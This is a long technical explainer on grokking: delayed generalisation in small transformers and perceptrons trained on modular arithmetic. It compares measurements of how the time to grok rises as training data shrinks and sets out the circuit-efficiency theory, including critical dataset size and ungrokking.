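# Why the time to grok rises sharply as training data shrinks, and what theories of grokking leave unexplained

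## What grokking is, and the three questions left open

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first learns to answer every training example correctly but does badly on examples it has never seen. After a long period of further training with no visible benefit, its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs to nearly 100%. Engineers would not usually expect this climb. They usually stop training once performance on unseen data starts to get worse, because they assume the network has begun to memorise and will not recover.

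In the first published case, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (*Grokking*, 2022) trained a small network on division modulo 97. This arithmetic uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96, and "x divided by y" means the number that, multiplied by y, leaves remainder x after division by 97. There are 9,312 such problems, since y cannot be 0, and the network trained on half of them. It answered almost all of these correctly in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps (small adjustments of the network's weights). On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed close to 1,000,000 steps to match its accuracy on the training half. Its loss on the unseen problems, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

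This run is the best-known example of grokking, but it differs from most of Power and colleagues' other experiments because it left out weight decay, a training term that steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. They omitted it to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential explanation that relies on weight decay, so as it stands it does not cover this run. They acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay.

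An OpenAI team discovered grokking by accident when a member who was training a network on modular addition went on holiday and forgot to stop the run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). The name comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" for an understanding so thorough that the observer merges with the thing observed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) use the word more narrowly, only for runs in which performance on training and unseen examples first diverges. This excludes runs in which both improve together, however abruptly, because they have no delay to explain.

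### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variations on one experiment. The experimenter picks an operation on two symbols and writes out a table of every pair and its answer. The operation is usually modular addition, which means adding a and b and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. The table has 9,409 entries for p = 97 and 12,769 for p = 113. A randomly chosen share of the entries, called the training fraction, is used for training, and the rest are used for testing. The network receives each number as an abstract symbol, so nothing tells it that 5 comes after 4. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the solver uses patterns in the visible cells to fill in the blank ones.

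The network is usually a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, with blocks of simple units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and set negative results to zero. The OpenAI network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. Nanda and colleagues used only one layer to make their network easier to analyze. Other experiments use a multilayer perceptron, an older design made only of these simple units. The setup has changed little since then. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains both kinds of network on addition modulo 97, with 1,882 pairs for training and 7,527 for testing.

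For each possible answer the network outputs a score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the average, over the training examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This loss never quite reaches zero. A network with every training answer right can still lower it by raising the correct logits further above the others, so the weights still have somewhere to go after training accuracy reaches 100%. Weight decay pulls the other way. Varma and colleagues write the whole quantity that training lowers as

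L = L_cross-entropy + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights together, ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of the decay.

The training algorithm is usually AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each weight and shrinks the weights directly, separately from the gradient of the loss. Nanda et al. and Varma et al. both use a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1, and the entire training set at every step, so each step is one epoch, or one pass through the training data.

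The random seed, which fixes the starting weights, affects when a network generalises more than when it memorises. In five runs that differed only in their seeds, Nanda and colleagues found that the network always finished memorising by about step 1,400 but generalised at different times. The training fraction matters too. The same kind of network generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the table, but below that it generalised after a delay, which grew as the fraction fell.

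These experiments are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, which is much of their appeal, but they are far from practical machine learning. Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do.

### Two ways of being right

Most accounts of grokking start from the idea that a network can get the training set right in two ways. Varma and colleagues use the word circuit for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. A memorising circuit works like a lookup table and is right only on the pairs it has stored, while a generalising circuit implements the rule and so is right on unseen pairs as well. Both can contribute to a network's logits at the same time, and on this view grokking is the network's shift from relying on the memorising circuit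 to relying on the generalising one.

An experiment at the University of Maryland, described in Quanta Magazine, clearly shows the shift from memorizing to generalizing. The researchers put random errors into the training answers. At first the network learned the errors along with everything else. After it grokked, it gave the correct answers even to training examples with wrong labels, which a lookup table of those labels could not do.

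Researchers understand the generalising mechanism far better than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues say they do not know what algorithm these networks use to memorise. They estimate the strength of memorisation by subtracting from the logits the part that the rule accounts for, and they warn that this tends to overstate the strength of the generalising circuit.

### How a network adds with sines and cosines

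Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule-based part for addition modulo p = 113. Their network turns addition into rotation. For some whole number k, each number n sits on a circle at k·n/p of a full turn from the starting point. Rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the position of a + b. Adding p adds exactly k full turns, so a + b and its remainder modulo p have the same position.

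In terms of angles, write w = 2πk/p. The network's first layer converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The middle layers multiply and combine these according to the school identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For every candidate answer c, the output layer then computes

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

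This last quantity equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The network repeats the calculation for a few values of k, called its key frequencies, and adds up the results to get the logit for c.

The sum 100 + 20 modulo 113, which equals 7, shows why the network needs several frequencies. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, the number 100 sits 0.389 of a turn round the circle and 20 sits at 0.478, which add up to 0.867. The number 7 also sits at 0.867, so the angle between it and the sum is zero and it scores the cosine of that angle, 1. But 15 sits at 0.858 and scores 0.998, so a network with only this frequency could barely tell the two apart. At k = 35, the sum and 7 both sit at 0.168 of a turn, but 15 is almost on the opposite side of the circle and scores −0.990. Over all five frequencies, weighted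 equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.40. The number 23 scores higher than 15, at about 2.59, but that is still little more than half the score of the right answer.

The trained network weights its five waves somewhat unequally, but a weighted sum of this form accounts for 95% of the variation in its logits. Nanda and colleagues also tested this account by deleting parts of the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything outside the five lowered the loss by 70%, so those other components had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

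Those five frequencies aren't special to addition. Four more runs with other seeds settled on three or four frequencies each, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later found networks that use a different method, which also arranges the numbers on a circle but combines them differently. Quanta Magazine reports that the two methods and their variants covered only about 40% of the solutions in that group's networks, and that the group could not interpret the rest.

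Once the key frequencies are known, researchers can track the generalising circuit's growth through the saved stages of a run. One measure devised by Nanda and colleagues removes the key frequencies from the logits and records how much the training loss rises. In their main run, the network memorised until about step 1,400. From then until about step 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but removing the key frequencies raised the training loss more and more, so the network was already relying more on the rule. Test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. The sudden improvement on test data therefore came at the end of a gradual change. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when that improvement will come.

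### The three questions

Varma and colleagues built on this picture to explain mainly which circuit ends up stronger. They argue that, once the training set is large enough, a generalising circuit produces larger logits for the same parameter norm, so weight decay shifts the network towards it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of AI systems, still summarises grokking in these terms. In a paragraph on future work, Varma and colleagues name three puzzles that their account does not explain.

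The first question is why the time to grok rises "super-exponentially" as the dataset shrinks, meaning that each example removed multiplies the time by a larger factor than the last, rather than by the same factor as in exponential growth. Before Varma and colleagues, Ziming Liu and colleagues asked in a 2022 paper why the time diverges as the training set shrinks towards a critical point, according to Kolber's *Grokking* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Heidelberg University. Papers also disagree about the shape of the curve. Power and colleagues, whose plot Varma and colleagues cite for the super-exponential claim, called the increase exponential, as does *Predator-Prey Model* (2025), whereas *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law in which halving the training fraction roughly quadruples the time. A theoretical derivation is also missing.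 *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures how generalisation time varies with model and dataset size, but leaves deriving its scaling laws to future work. An answer would matter because a theory that predicts which circuit a network will end up with, but not when, cannot distinguish a network that will never generalise from one whose training stopped too early.

Their second question is how random initialisation interacts with efficiency, the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given parameter norm, to determine which circuits gradient descent finds. Varma and colleagues saw large differences in efficiency between runs with different seeds. They suspect that many circuits can implement the same algorithm with different efficiencies, and that in modular addition the choice of key frequencies may explain some of the difference, but they did not test this. If they are right,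 a theory of generalisation cannot consider only data and architecture, because two networks that share both may still reach different solutions.

The third open question is why generalising circuits develop more slowly than memorising ones. Grokking depends on this difference: when Varma and colleagues simulated one circuit of each kind and let both learn equally fast, the delay disappeared. But they had set the speeds by hand. In real networks trained on tasks like modular addition, they expect the cause to be something other than unusually large starting weights, but they do not say what. Until someone identifies it, anyone building a theory of generalisation has to assume the order in which the two solutions appear, and cannot predict on which new tasks training long past a perfect fit would improve generalisation.

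## How fast the time to grok rises as data is removed

Power and colleagues measured the rise on a less symmetrical task than modular addition. The task uses the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which form the permutation group S5. Doing one rearrangement after another has the same result as some single rearrangement, and the network has to predict that result from the first two. The full table of pairs has 14,400 entries, so one percentage point of it is 144 examples.

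Power et al. (2022) trained their usual two-layer transformer with seven random seeds at each training fraction, for up to 500,000 steps. They recorded the median number of steps until accuracy on unseen pairs first reached 99%. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from it lengthened this median by 40–50%. The time needed to fit the training pairs stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and mostly fell as the training set shrank, so the growth is in the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing to unseen ones.

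In most supervised learning, less data means worse final accuracy. In Power and colleagues' experiments, final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of data fractions, but training took longer as data was removed. They describe this as trading computation for data, and report a similar pattern on every task their networks could learn. They give a rate only for S5, where the time rises by 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed. At that rate, it doubles about every two points and grows by a factor of 5.4 to 7.6 as the data falls from 30% to 25%.

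### Two attempts to fit a curve

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, wanted a rule for when to give up on a run, so they estimated how long generalisation takes at each training fraction r. Their transformer had the same size and weight decay as the OpenAI one, but they used a learning rate ten times lower (0.0001) and the whole training set at every step. They recorded the first step at which accuracy on unseen pairs reached 100%, and fitted

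T = a·r^(−γ) + b

For addition modulo 97, at training fractions of 20% and above, they found γ = 7.73, a = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ and b ≈ 1,443. They define r as a fraction between 0 and 1, but the numbers make sense only if r is in percent. The formula gives about 10¹⁹ steps with r = 0.3, but about 5,600 with r = 30, 18,500 with r = 25 and 97,000 with r = 20. Going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by 3.3. Without b, which is roughly the time the task takes when data is plentiful, the factor would be 4.1. The formula is only a rough guide even to their own runs. At 50% it gives about 1,500 steps, while an example run they plot took about 7,000, possibly with other settings.

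Their fit for S5 is harder to reconcile with Power and colleagues' result. It has γ = 1.18, a = 1.85 × 10⁶ and b = 0, so the same cut from 30% to 25% lengthens training by only 24%. The task, network size and weight decay match. The learning rate, the number of examples per step and the accuracy threshold differ, and neither paper tests which of these matters. Unless one of the measurements is unreliable, the way a network is trained can determine whether that cut makes training take a quarter longer or several times longer.

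Anish Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* covers many more settings, but with multilayer perceptrons instead of transformers. The 384 configurations combine two tasks (addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97), three widths, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and training fractions of 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%. Each configuration ran with one seed for up to 150,000 steps, and the time to grok is the first step at which accuracy on unseen pairs reaches 95%. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 reached that accuracy within the step limit. Across those 297, the time to grok varies as the training fraction to the power −2.04, with a standard error of 0.12. If this relationship held below 30%, cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% would make the time to grok 1.45 times as long. Notsawo and colleagues reported two such exponents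 for transformers, though Kataria writes that nobody has yet measured any.

| Source | Task and network | Fractions and runs | Accuracy threshold and budget | Time at 25% relative to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | S5, transformer | Rate given near 25–30%, 7 seeds | 99%, 500,000 steps | 5.4–7.6 |
| Notsawo and colleagues | Addition mod 97, transformer | 20% and above, seeds not stated | 100%, budget not stated | 3.3 |
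| Notsawo and colleagues | S5, transformer | Lower limit and seeds not stated | 100%, budget not stated | 1.24 |
| Kataria | Addition mod 113 and division mod 97, perceptrons | 30–97%, one seed per configuration | 95%, 150,000 steps | 1.45 (extrapolated) |

### Why Kataria's exponent is so small

The choice of training fractions could account for much of the gap. Kataria's four fractions run from 30% to 97%. At those fractions, Notsawo and colleagues' curve for addition gives about 5,600, 1,520, 1,450 and 1,440 steps, so the time falls steeply between 30% and 50% and then barely changes. Because most of the range is flat, a single power law through the four points has an exponent of about −1.1, even shallower than Kataria's, although the curve they come from has an exponent of −7.73.

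The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised after 150,000 steps. These are the slowest runs in the sweep, and many of them used weak weight decay. At the lowest setting, 0.1, fewer than 60% of configurations generalised. If the missing runs also cluster at the 30% training fraction, as the overall trend suggests, leaving them out makes generalisation at 30% look faster than it is and flattens the curve. Kataria also fitted a second model to all 356 runs, treating those that had not generalised as taking longer than 150,000 steps. The paper reports that this model's coefficients have the same signs as the first model's, but matching signs don't show whether the exponent is still about −2.

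Pooling is also a problem, because −2.04 averages over settings in which data matters to different degrees. According to Kataria's interaction terms, removing data increases the time to grok more when weight decay is weak. Kataria also left out one training fraction at a time and predicted its runs from the others. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten was wrong by a factor of more than 2.65. Extrapolating to a training fraction of 25% is riskier still, because it is outside the measured range. Transformers seem no easier to summarise, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that quantitative predictions needed a new calibration for each training protocol.

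### Exponential, power law or threshold

The disagreement over the shape of the curve is easier to follow with the candidate formulas written out:

- Exponential growth, T ∝ e^(−kr): each percentage point removed multiplies the time by the same factor.
- A power law, T ∝ r^(−γ): each halving of the training fraction multiplies the time by the same factor.
- Growth towards a finite threshold, T ∝ (r − r_c)^(−ν): the time becomes infinite at some fraction r_c above zero, and below it the network never generalises.

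Researchers usually plot the logarithm of the time against the training fraction r, which makes an exponential a straight line with slope −k. A power law has slope −γ/r, which gets steeper as r falls because one percentage point is a bigger share of 20% than of 30%. With γ = 10, going from 30% to 29% adds 40% to the time, and going from 20% to 19% adds 67%. The threshold curve has slope −ν/(r − r_c), which also gets steeper as r falls. Varma and colleagues call the growth "super-exponential", which rules out a plain exponential but fits both a power law and a true threshold. Power and colleagues call it "exponential", but they give a single rate for training fractions near 25–30%, and any of the three formulas can reproduce one local rate.

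Suppose that each formula has to match a rise of 45% per point over the five points from 30% to 25%, and that the threshold, if there is one, lies at 20%. The power law then needs γ ≈ 10.2 and the threshold curve needs ν ≈ 2.7. At 27.5%, halfway through the range, the three predictions are still within a fifth of one another, a difference that a handful of seeds could easily hide. Below 25% they separate:

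| Cut in training fraction | Exponential | Power law | Threshold at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 25% | 6.4 times longer | 6.4 times longer | 6.4 times longer |
| 25% to 22% | 3.0 | 3.7 | 12 |
| 25% to 21% | 4.4 | 5.9 | 75 |
| 25% to 20% | 6.4 | 9.7 | never generalises |

A lower threshold would be harder to detect. If r_c were 10%, cutting the training data from 25% to 20% would multiply the time to grok by about 14, not far from the power law's 9.7. A power law is the threshold formula with r_c = 0, so one can test for a threshold by estimating r_c and checking whether its margin of error includes zero.

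Distinguishing a power law from a threshold takes closely spaced fractions well below 25%, with many seeds at each and a count of the runs that never generalised within the step budget. A larger budget also helps. Suppose a network just manages to generalise at 25% within some number of steps. If the power law above is right, ten times as many steps would let it generalise at 20%, and a hundred times as many at 16%. If there is a threshold at 20%, the same increases would reach only about 22% and 21%, and no budget would reach 20%.

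*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) meets several of these requirements. It keeps one small transformer and one optimiser fixed and varies the modulus over 13 primes from 53 to 251 and the training fraction from 15% to 80%, with 50 seeds per condition. A follow-up on addition tests every percentage point from 36% to 46% for six primes up to 397, also with 50 seeds per condition, for a total of 3,300 runs. But every run stops at 40,000 steps. If a network needed 20,000 steps at a training fraction of 40% and the time grew at Power and colleagues' rate, it would need more than 40,000 steps by the time the fraction fell to 37%, and would look like a network that never generalises. The follow-up's range is also well above the 20% at which Notsawo and colleagues' transformer still generalised, so a threshold between 36% and 46% may be specific to the modulus and training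 recipe rather than a property of modular addition in general.

### Thresholds that depend on when training stops

A smaller replication shows how a limit on training time can create an apparent threshold. Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Exploring Grokking*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 97. With 30% of the pairs, it reached 100% accuracy on the unseen ones after about 9,100 steps. With 15%, it showed no improvement in 25,000 epochs, which they count as a failure to generalise. But if the time followed a power law with Notsawo and colleagues' exponent of −7.73, halving the data would multiply it by about 212, to some 1.9 million steps. Either a power law or a threshold would therefore predict the failure within 25,000 epochs.

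*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines the "critical data size" as the smallest number of examples with which a model fits its training set and also reaches its best test accuracy. Varma and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for a different quantity, the size at which memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. On addition modulo 113, Zhu and colleagues' one-layer transformer generalised after about 3,500 steps at the critical data size and after about 500 steps with plenty of data. It memorised the training pairs within about 500 steps at every size. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, roughly 8% and 12% of the table, it did not reach 50% accuracy on unseen pairs. Their definition sets no training time, so the critical data size they measured could fall with longer training.

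Zhu and colleagues also looked for the effect in real text. They induced grokking in a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative by multiplying its starting weights by ten and using weak weight decay. The network took about 350,000 steps to jump from chance to about 87% accuracy. Below the critical data size it still reached about 67%, and accuracy improved gradually with more data. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five points. A film review often contains several clues to its verdict, so a network that has learned only some of them can still classify many reviews correctly, whereas modular addition has one exact rule. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the size of the datasets and the complexity of language make the change smoother, but they do not test either explanation.

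The effect of model size on the amount of data needed also varies between experiments. Larger models needed more data in the IMDB experiments, but in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), larger one-layer transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on modular addition with less. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks and training recipes differ. A fixed training budget may also explain part of the modular addition result. In Kataria's sweep, doubling a network's width made it grok about 1.2 times faster. If larger transformers are also faster, they will reach a given accuracy within that budget with fewer examples, even if neither size has a true data threshold.

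### What else changes between experiments

The size of the rise can depend on whether time is measured in steps or epochs. The two are the same for Notsawo and colleagues and for Kataria, who used full-batch training. Power and colleagues used 512 examples per step, so a smaller training set means fewer steps per epoch. When their training data falls from 30% to 25%, the time to grok grows by a factor of 5.4 to 7.6 in steps, or 6.5 to 9.1 in epochs. Measuring in epochs therefore makes the gap between the studies slightly wider.

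Batch size, the number of examples per step, also affects the time to grok. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) predicts how the time to move from memorising to generalising depends on batch size, learning rate and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and reports that runs on S5, ten for each setting, match the prediction. It also finds that 16-bit arithmetic can make grokking numerically unstable, and its own runs use 32-bit. Studies with different batch sizes can therefore disagree about the time to grok at the same data fraction. If the effect of batch size varies with the amount of data, they will also disagree about how steeply that time rises as data is removed.

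The accuracy threshold seems to matter less, at least in Kataria's data. Raising it from 85% to 99% changed the exponent from −2.15 to −1.88, so cutting the data from 30% to 25% would multiply the time to grok by 1.41 instead of 1.48. Part of that change may come from the 14 runs that passed 85% but never reached 99%, which the 99% fit leaves out. The threshold could matter more near the steep part of the curve. *Predator-Prey Model* lowers its threshold to 95% for experiments with reduced data because accuracy there fluctuates strongly once it is high, and the time to reach a stricter threshold would partly reflect those fluctuations.

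How the problem is encoded can also shift the curve. Hu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's published code, which encodes each number, operator and equals sign as one entry in a large dictionary. With that code, accuracy on unseen pairs began to rise only at a training fraction of about 40%, whereas their simpler encoding worked at 30%. They attribute the difference to the encoding, but the simpler version also seems to have used a smaller network and full-batch training.

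The order of the examples can have a much larger effect. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network trained on about 0.3% of all pairs generalised when the examples came in a structured order. When the same examples came in random order, the network memorised them and showed no generalisation within 5,000 epochs. The paper suggests that the usual minimum of 25–35% may be an artefact of random ordering. The result is less extreme than the percentage implies, because the modulus was around 10,000 and 0.3% of the table was still 300,000 examples, over 30 times the whole table for p = 97. Ordering also can't explain every delay, because the networks in Notsawo and colleagues' and Kataria's experiments grokked late under full-batch training, which has no order since each step uses every example.

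### When more data does not help

Removing examples from a modular addition table makes the training set smaller and also leaves each number in fewer equations. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, separated the amount of training data from its composition in a different task. They invented a set of entities linked by random relations, and trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts (like "Barack's wife is Michelle") and on facts that follow from combining two of them (like the birth year of Barack's wife). They tested whether it could complete combinations it had not seen.

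With 2,000 entities and 7.2 combined facts per single fact, the network fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps, but got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right at that point. Near-perfect accuracy on those combinations took about 50 times as long. Raising the ratio sped up generalisation, and with 18 combined facts per single fact the network reached 96.7% accuracy before it finished fitting the training set. When Wang and colleagues kept the ratio at 9 and enlarged the dataset by adding entities, the gap between fitting and generalising hardly changed. They concluded that earlier work had wrongly focused on a critical amount of data, and they proposed a "critical data distribution" instead.

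However, they made the second comparison in epochs. They used a fixed 512 examples per step, so an epoch takes more steps with a larger dataset, and the same gap in epochs is a longer gap in steps. Their result also applies to modular addition only by analogy. With a fixed modulus, removing pairs at random changes both the number of examples and how often each number appears. Sweeps that vary both the modulus and the training fraction could help separate the effects of these two changes.

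*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports a task in which adding data eventually makes learning slower. The input is two strings of five DNA letters, so there are about a million possible inputs. The output is a six-by-six table of scores from the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a standard method for aligning genetic sequences. The algorithm computes each inner cell from three of its neighbours. So and colleagues trained small transformers on between 200 and 100,000 of the possible inputs, usually with five seeds per training-set size and a limit of 50,000 steps. They counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right.

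At first, more data led to faster generalisation, as in the grokking experiments. Beyond an intermediate dataset size, the number of steps needed to reach 98% accuracy on unseen inputs rose again. The same pattern appeared with three to eight layers and with batches of 80, 160 and 320 examples. For three-digit multiplication, however, learning time fell with more data and then levelled off. The slowdown appears only when time is measured in steps, since larger datasets still needed fewer passes through the data. The averages also leave out runs that missed the target, so learning looks faster than it was at sizes where only some seeds succeeded.

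To see how much the network was memorising, So and colleagues attached four random bits to each training answer. No rule predicts these bits, so the network has to memorise them. With little data, it learned the score tables and the random bits at about the same pace, and accuracy on unseen inputs stayed low. With more data, it learned the much longer tables before the four bits, which suggests that a partly learned rule was helping it to fit the training set. Memorising the bits took longer as the dataset grew. If the network also has to memorise parts of the tables until it has learned the whole rule, that memorisation could slow learning on large datasets, but the random bits do not measure it directly.

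Further experiments suggest that accidental patterns in small samples can help a model learn. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. So and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next eight rows from a starting row of 20 cells. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. Across all possible inputs, neither neighbour alone helps predict the result, so there is no easy first step towards learning the rule. In a small random sample, chance makes some single cells slightly informative, but this effect fades as the sample grows. Learning under Rule 90 slowed down when the training set was large. Under Rule 110, even one cell gives some information, and learning sped up with more data and then levelled off. Under Rule 150, only all three cells together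 are informative, and the models rarely generalised within the training limit.

So and colleagues then manipulated these patterns in Rule 90. When they trained only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones, which makes single cells informative, the network needed far fewer steps at large dataset sizes to reach 98% on an unchanged test set. They also built pairs of 2,000-example training sets with identical answers, and chose the inputs of one set in each pair so that no single cell predicted anything in the first transition. Over nine runs of each version, networks took longer on average to fit that one. Both changes also altered other properties of the inputs, and the researchers have not measured comparable patterns in the alignment task, where they first found the slowdown.

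## Circuit efficiency: which solution weight decay prefers

Measurements show that the time to grok grows as data is removed. Varma and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why the amount of data matters. In their theory, the size of the dataset determines which kind of circuit weight decay favours, and so whether a network should end up generalising. Experiments supported several of the theory's predictions, but none of these predictions concerns how long generalisation takes.

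### How weight decay ranks circuits

After a network has fitted its training set, larger logits still reduce the cross-entropy loss, but weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to produce them. Training settles where these two effects balance. Varma and colleagues argue that a more efficient circuit, one that produces larger logits for the same parameter norm, ends up stronger at that balance.

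On their account, three ingredients together produce grokking:

- The task has a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one, and both do well on the training set.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

As the generalising circuit develops, training can keep lowering the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.

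Varma and colleagues traced this shift in one run on addition modulo 113. By step 200 the network had perfect training accuracy, and its parameter norm was at its peak. By step 1,500 the generalising circuit gave the correct answer a larger logit than the memorising circuit did. The test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Between steps 200 and 1,500 both circuits' logits rose while the norm fell, so the network was becoming more efficient before one circuit displaced the other. They suggest that training may have been removing irrelevant weights.

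### Two circuits in a simulation

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated the competition without a neural network. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table, and training changes only its strength, w_G for the generalising table and w_M for the memorising one. The generalising table is right on all examples, while the memorising table is right on the training examples and confidently wrong on unseen ones. P_G and P_M are the parameter norms that the two circuits need at strength 1, so a smaller P means a more efficient circuit.

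The cost of extra strength depends on how quickly logits grow with the weights. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Running a circuit at strength w therefore takes a norm of w^(1/κ)·P, and the total loss is

L = L_cross-entropy + (α/2) · (w_G^(2/κ)·P_G² + w_M^(2/κ)·P_M²)

The two tables give identical logits on the training examples, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. The best solution is the cheapest way to divide that sum. If κ is 2 or more, each added unit of strength costs no more than the one before, and it is cheapest to give everything to the more efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, each added unit costs more than the one before, and it is cheapest to use both circuits in the ratio

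w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation uses κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent 3. If the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the generalising circuit, the generalising circuit should end up eight times as strong.

A separate mechanism controls how fast each circuit learns. Each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, both of which change during training. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows the circuit's growth. In both circuits, one number starts at zero. The other starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising one, so the generalising circuit initially grows 40,000 times more slowly.

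| Ingredients | P_G, P_M | Starting values (generalising, memorising) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | Test loss falls with training loss |

With all three ingredients, the generalising circuit started to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one, while the total norm fell. The simulation shows that these ingredients can produce grokking curves, but real circuits are not separate tables. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, Varma called the independence of the two circuits "completely unrealistic". He said a network's memorising and generalising solutions get much of their norm from the same weights, far more than chance would explain.

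### The critical dataset size

The simulation takes the two efficiencies as given. To explain where they come from, Varma and colleagues compare a network trained on D examples with one trained on the same examples plus one more. On average, the second network cannot be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would also have been a better solution for the original D examples, with a similar cross-entropy and a smaller penalty. The first network needs no change if it already gets the new example right, but needs extra norm to correct a wrong answer.

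A generalising circuit already gets new examples right, so its efficiency should not depend on D. A memorising circuit has to change for nearly every new example, so its efficiency should fall as D grows. With only a handful of examples, storing them should take less norm than implementing the rule. Somewhere in between, the two kinds of circuit are equally efficient:

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

D_crit is the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours generalisation well above this size and memorisation well below it. The decay strength, α, multiplies both penalties equally, so it should not affect D_crit. If a task has few possible inputs, even a dataset containing all of them could be smaller than D_crit.

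The argument compares the best solutions available at each dataset size. It therefore assumes that training finds solutions close to the best, which is not guaranteed.

### Testing the theory on addition modulo 113

To measure the two efficiencies, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They trained the memorising networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. They trained the generalising networks on large datasets and checked that the cosine waves of the addition rule made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the seed, the weight decay and the dataset size. The memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce logits of a given size when they had more examples to store, while the generalising networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. The memorising networks also varied more from run to run, and at the extremes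 they were more efficient than the generalising ones.

Random answers may make memorising look less efficient than it is, however. Since a + b equals b + a, a network that memorises real sums can store each pair once and use it in both orders, but with independent random answers it must store each order separately. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* avoided this problem in its own memorisation tests by assigning the same random answer to both orders of each pair. If memorising real sums is more efficient than memorising random answers, the true critical size is higher, though the efficiency of memorising would still fall as data is added.

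The crossing also implies that a network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise, because weight decay should favour memorisation again if training continues on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table, then continued on subsets. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but on small enough subsets accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed. With different strengths of weight decay, accuracy dropped at almost the same subset size, as the theory predicts. Many networks also ungrokked in nine further tasks from modular arithmetic and permutation groups, and for most tasks the drop again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

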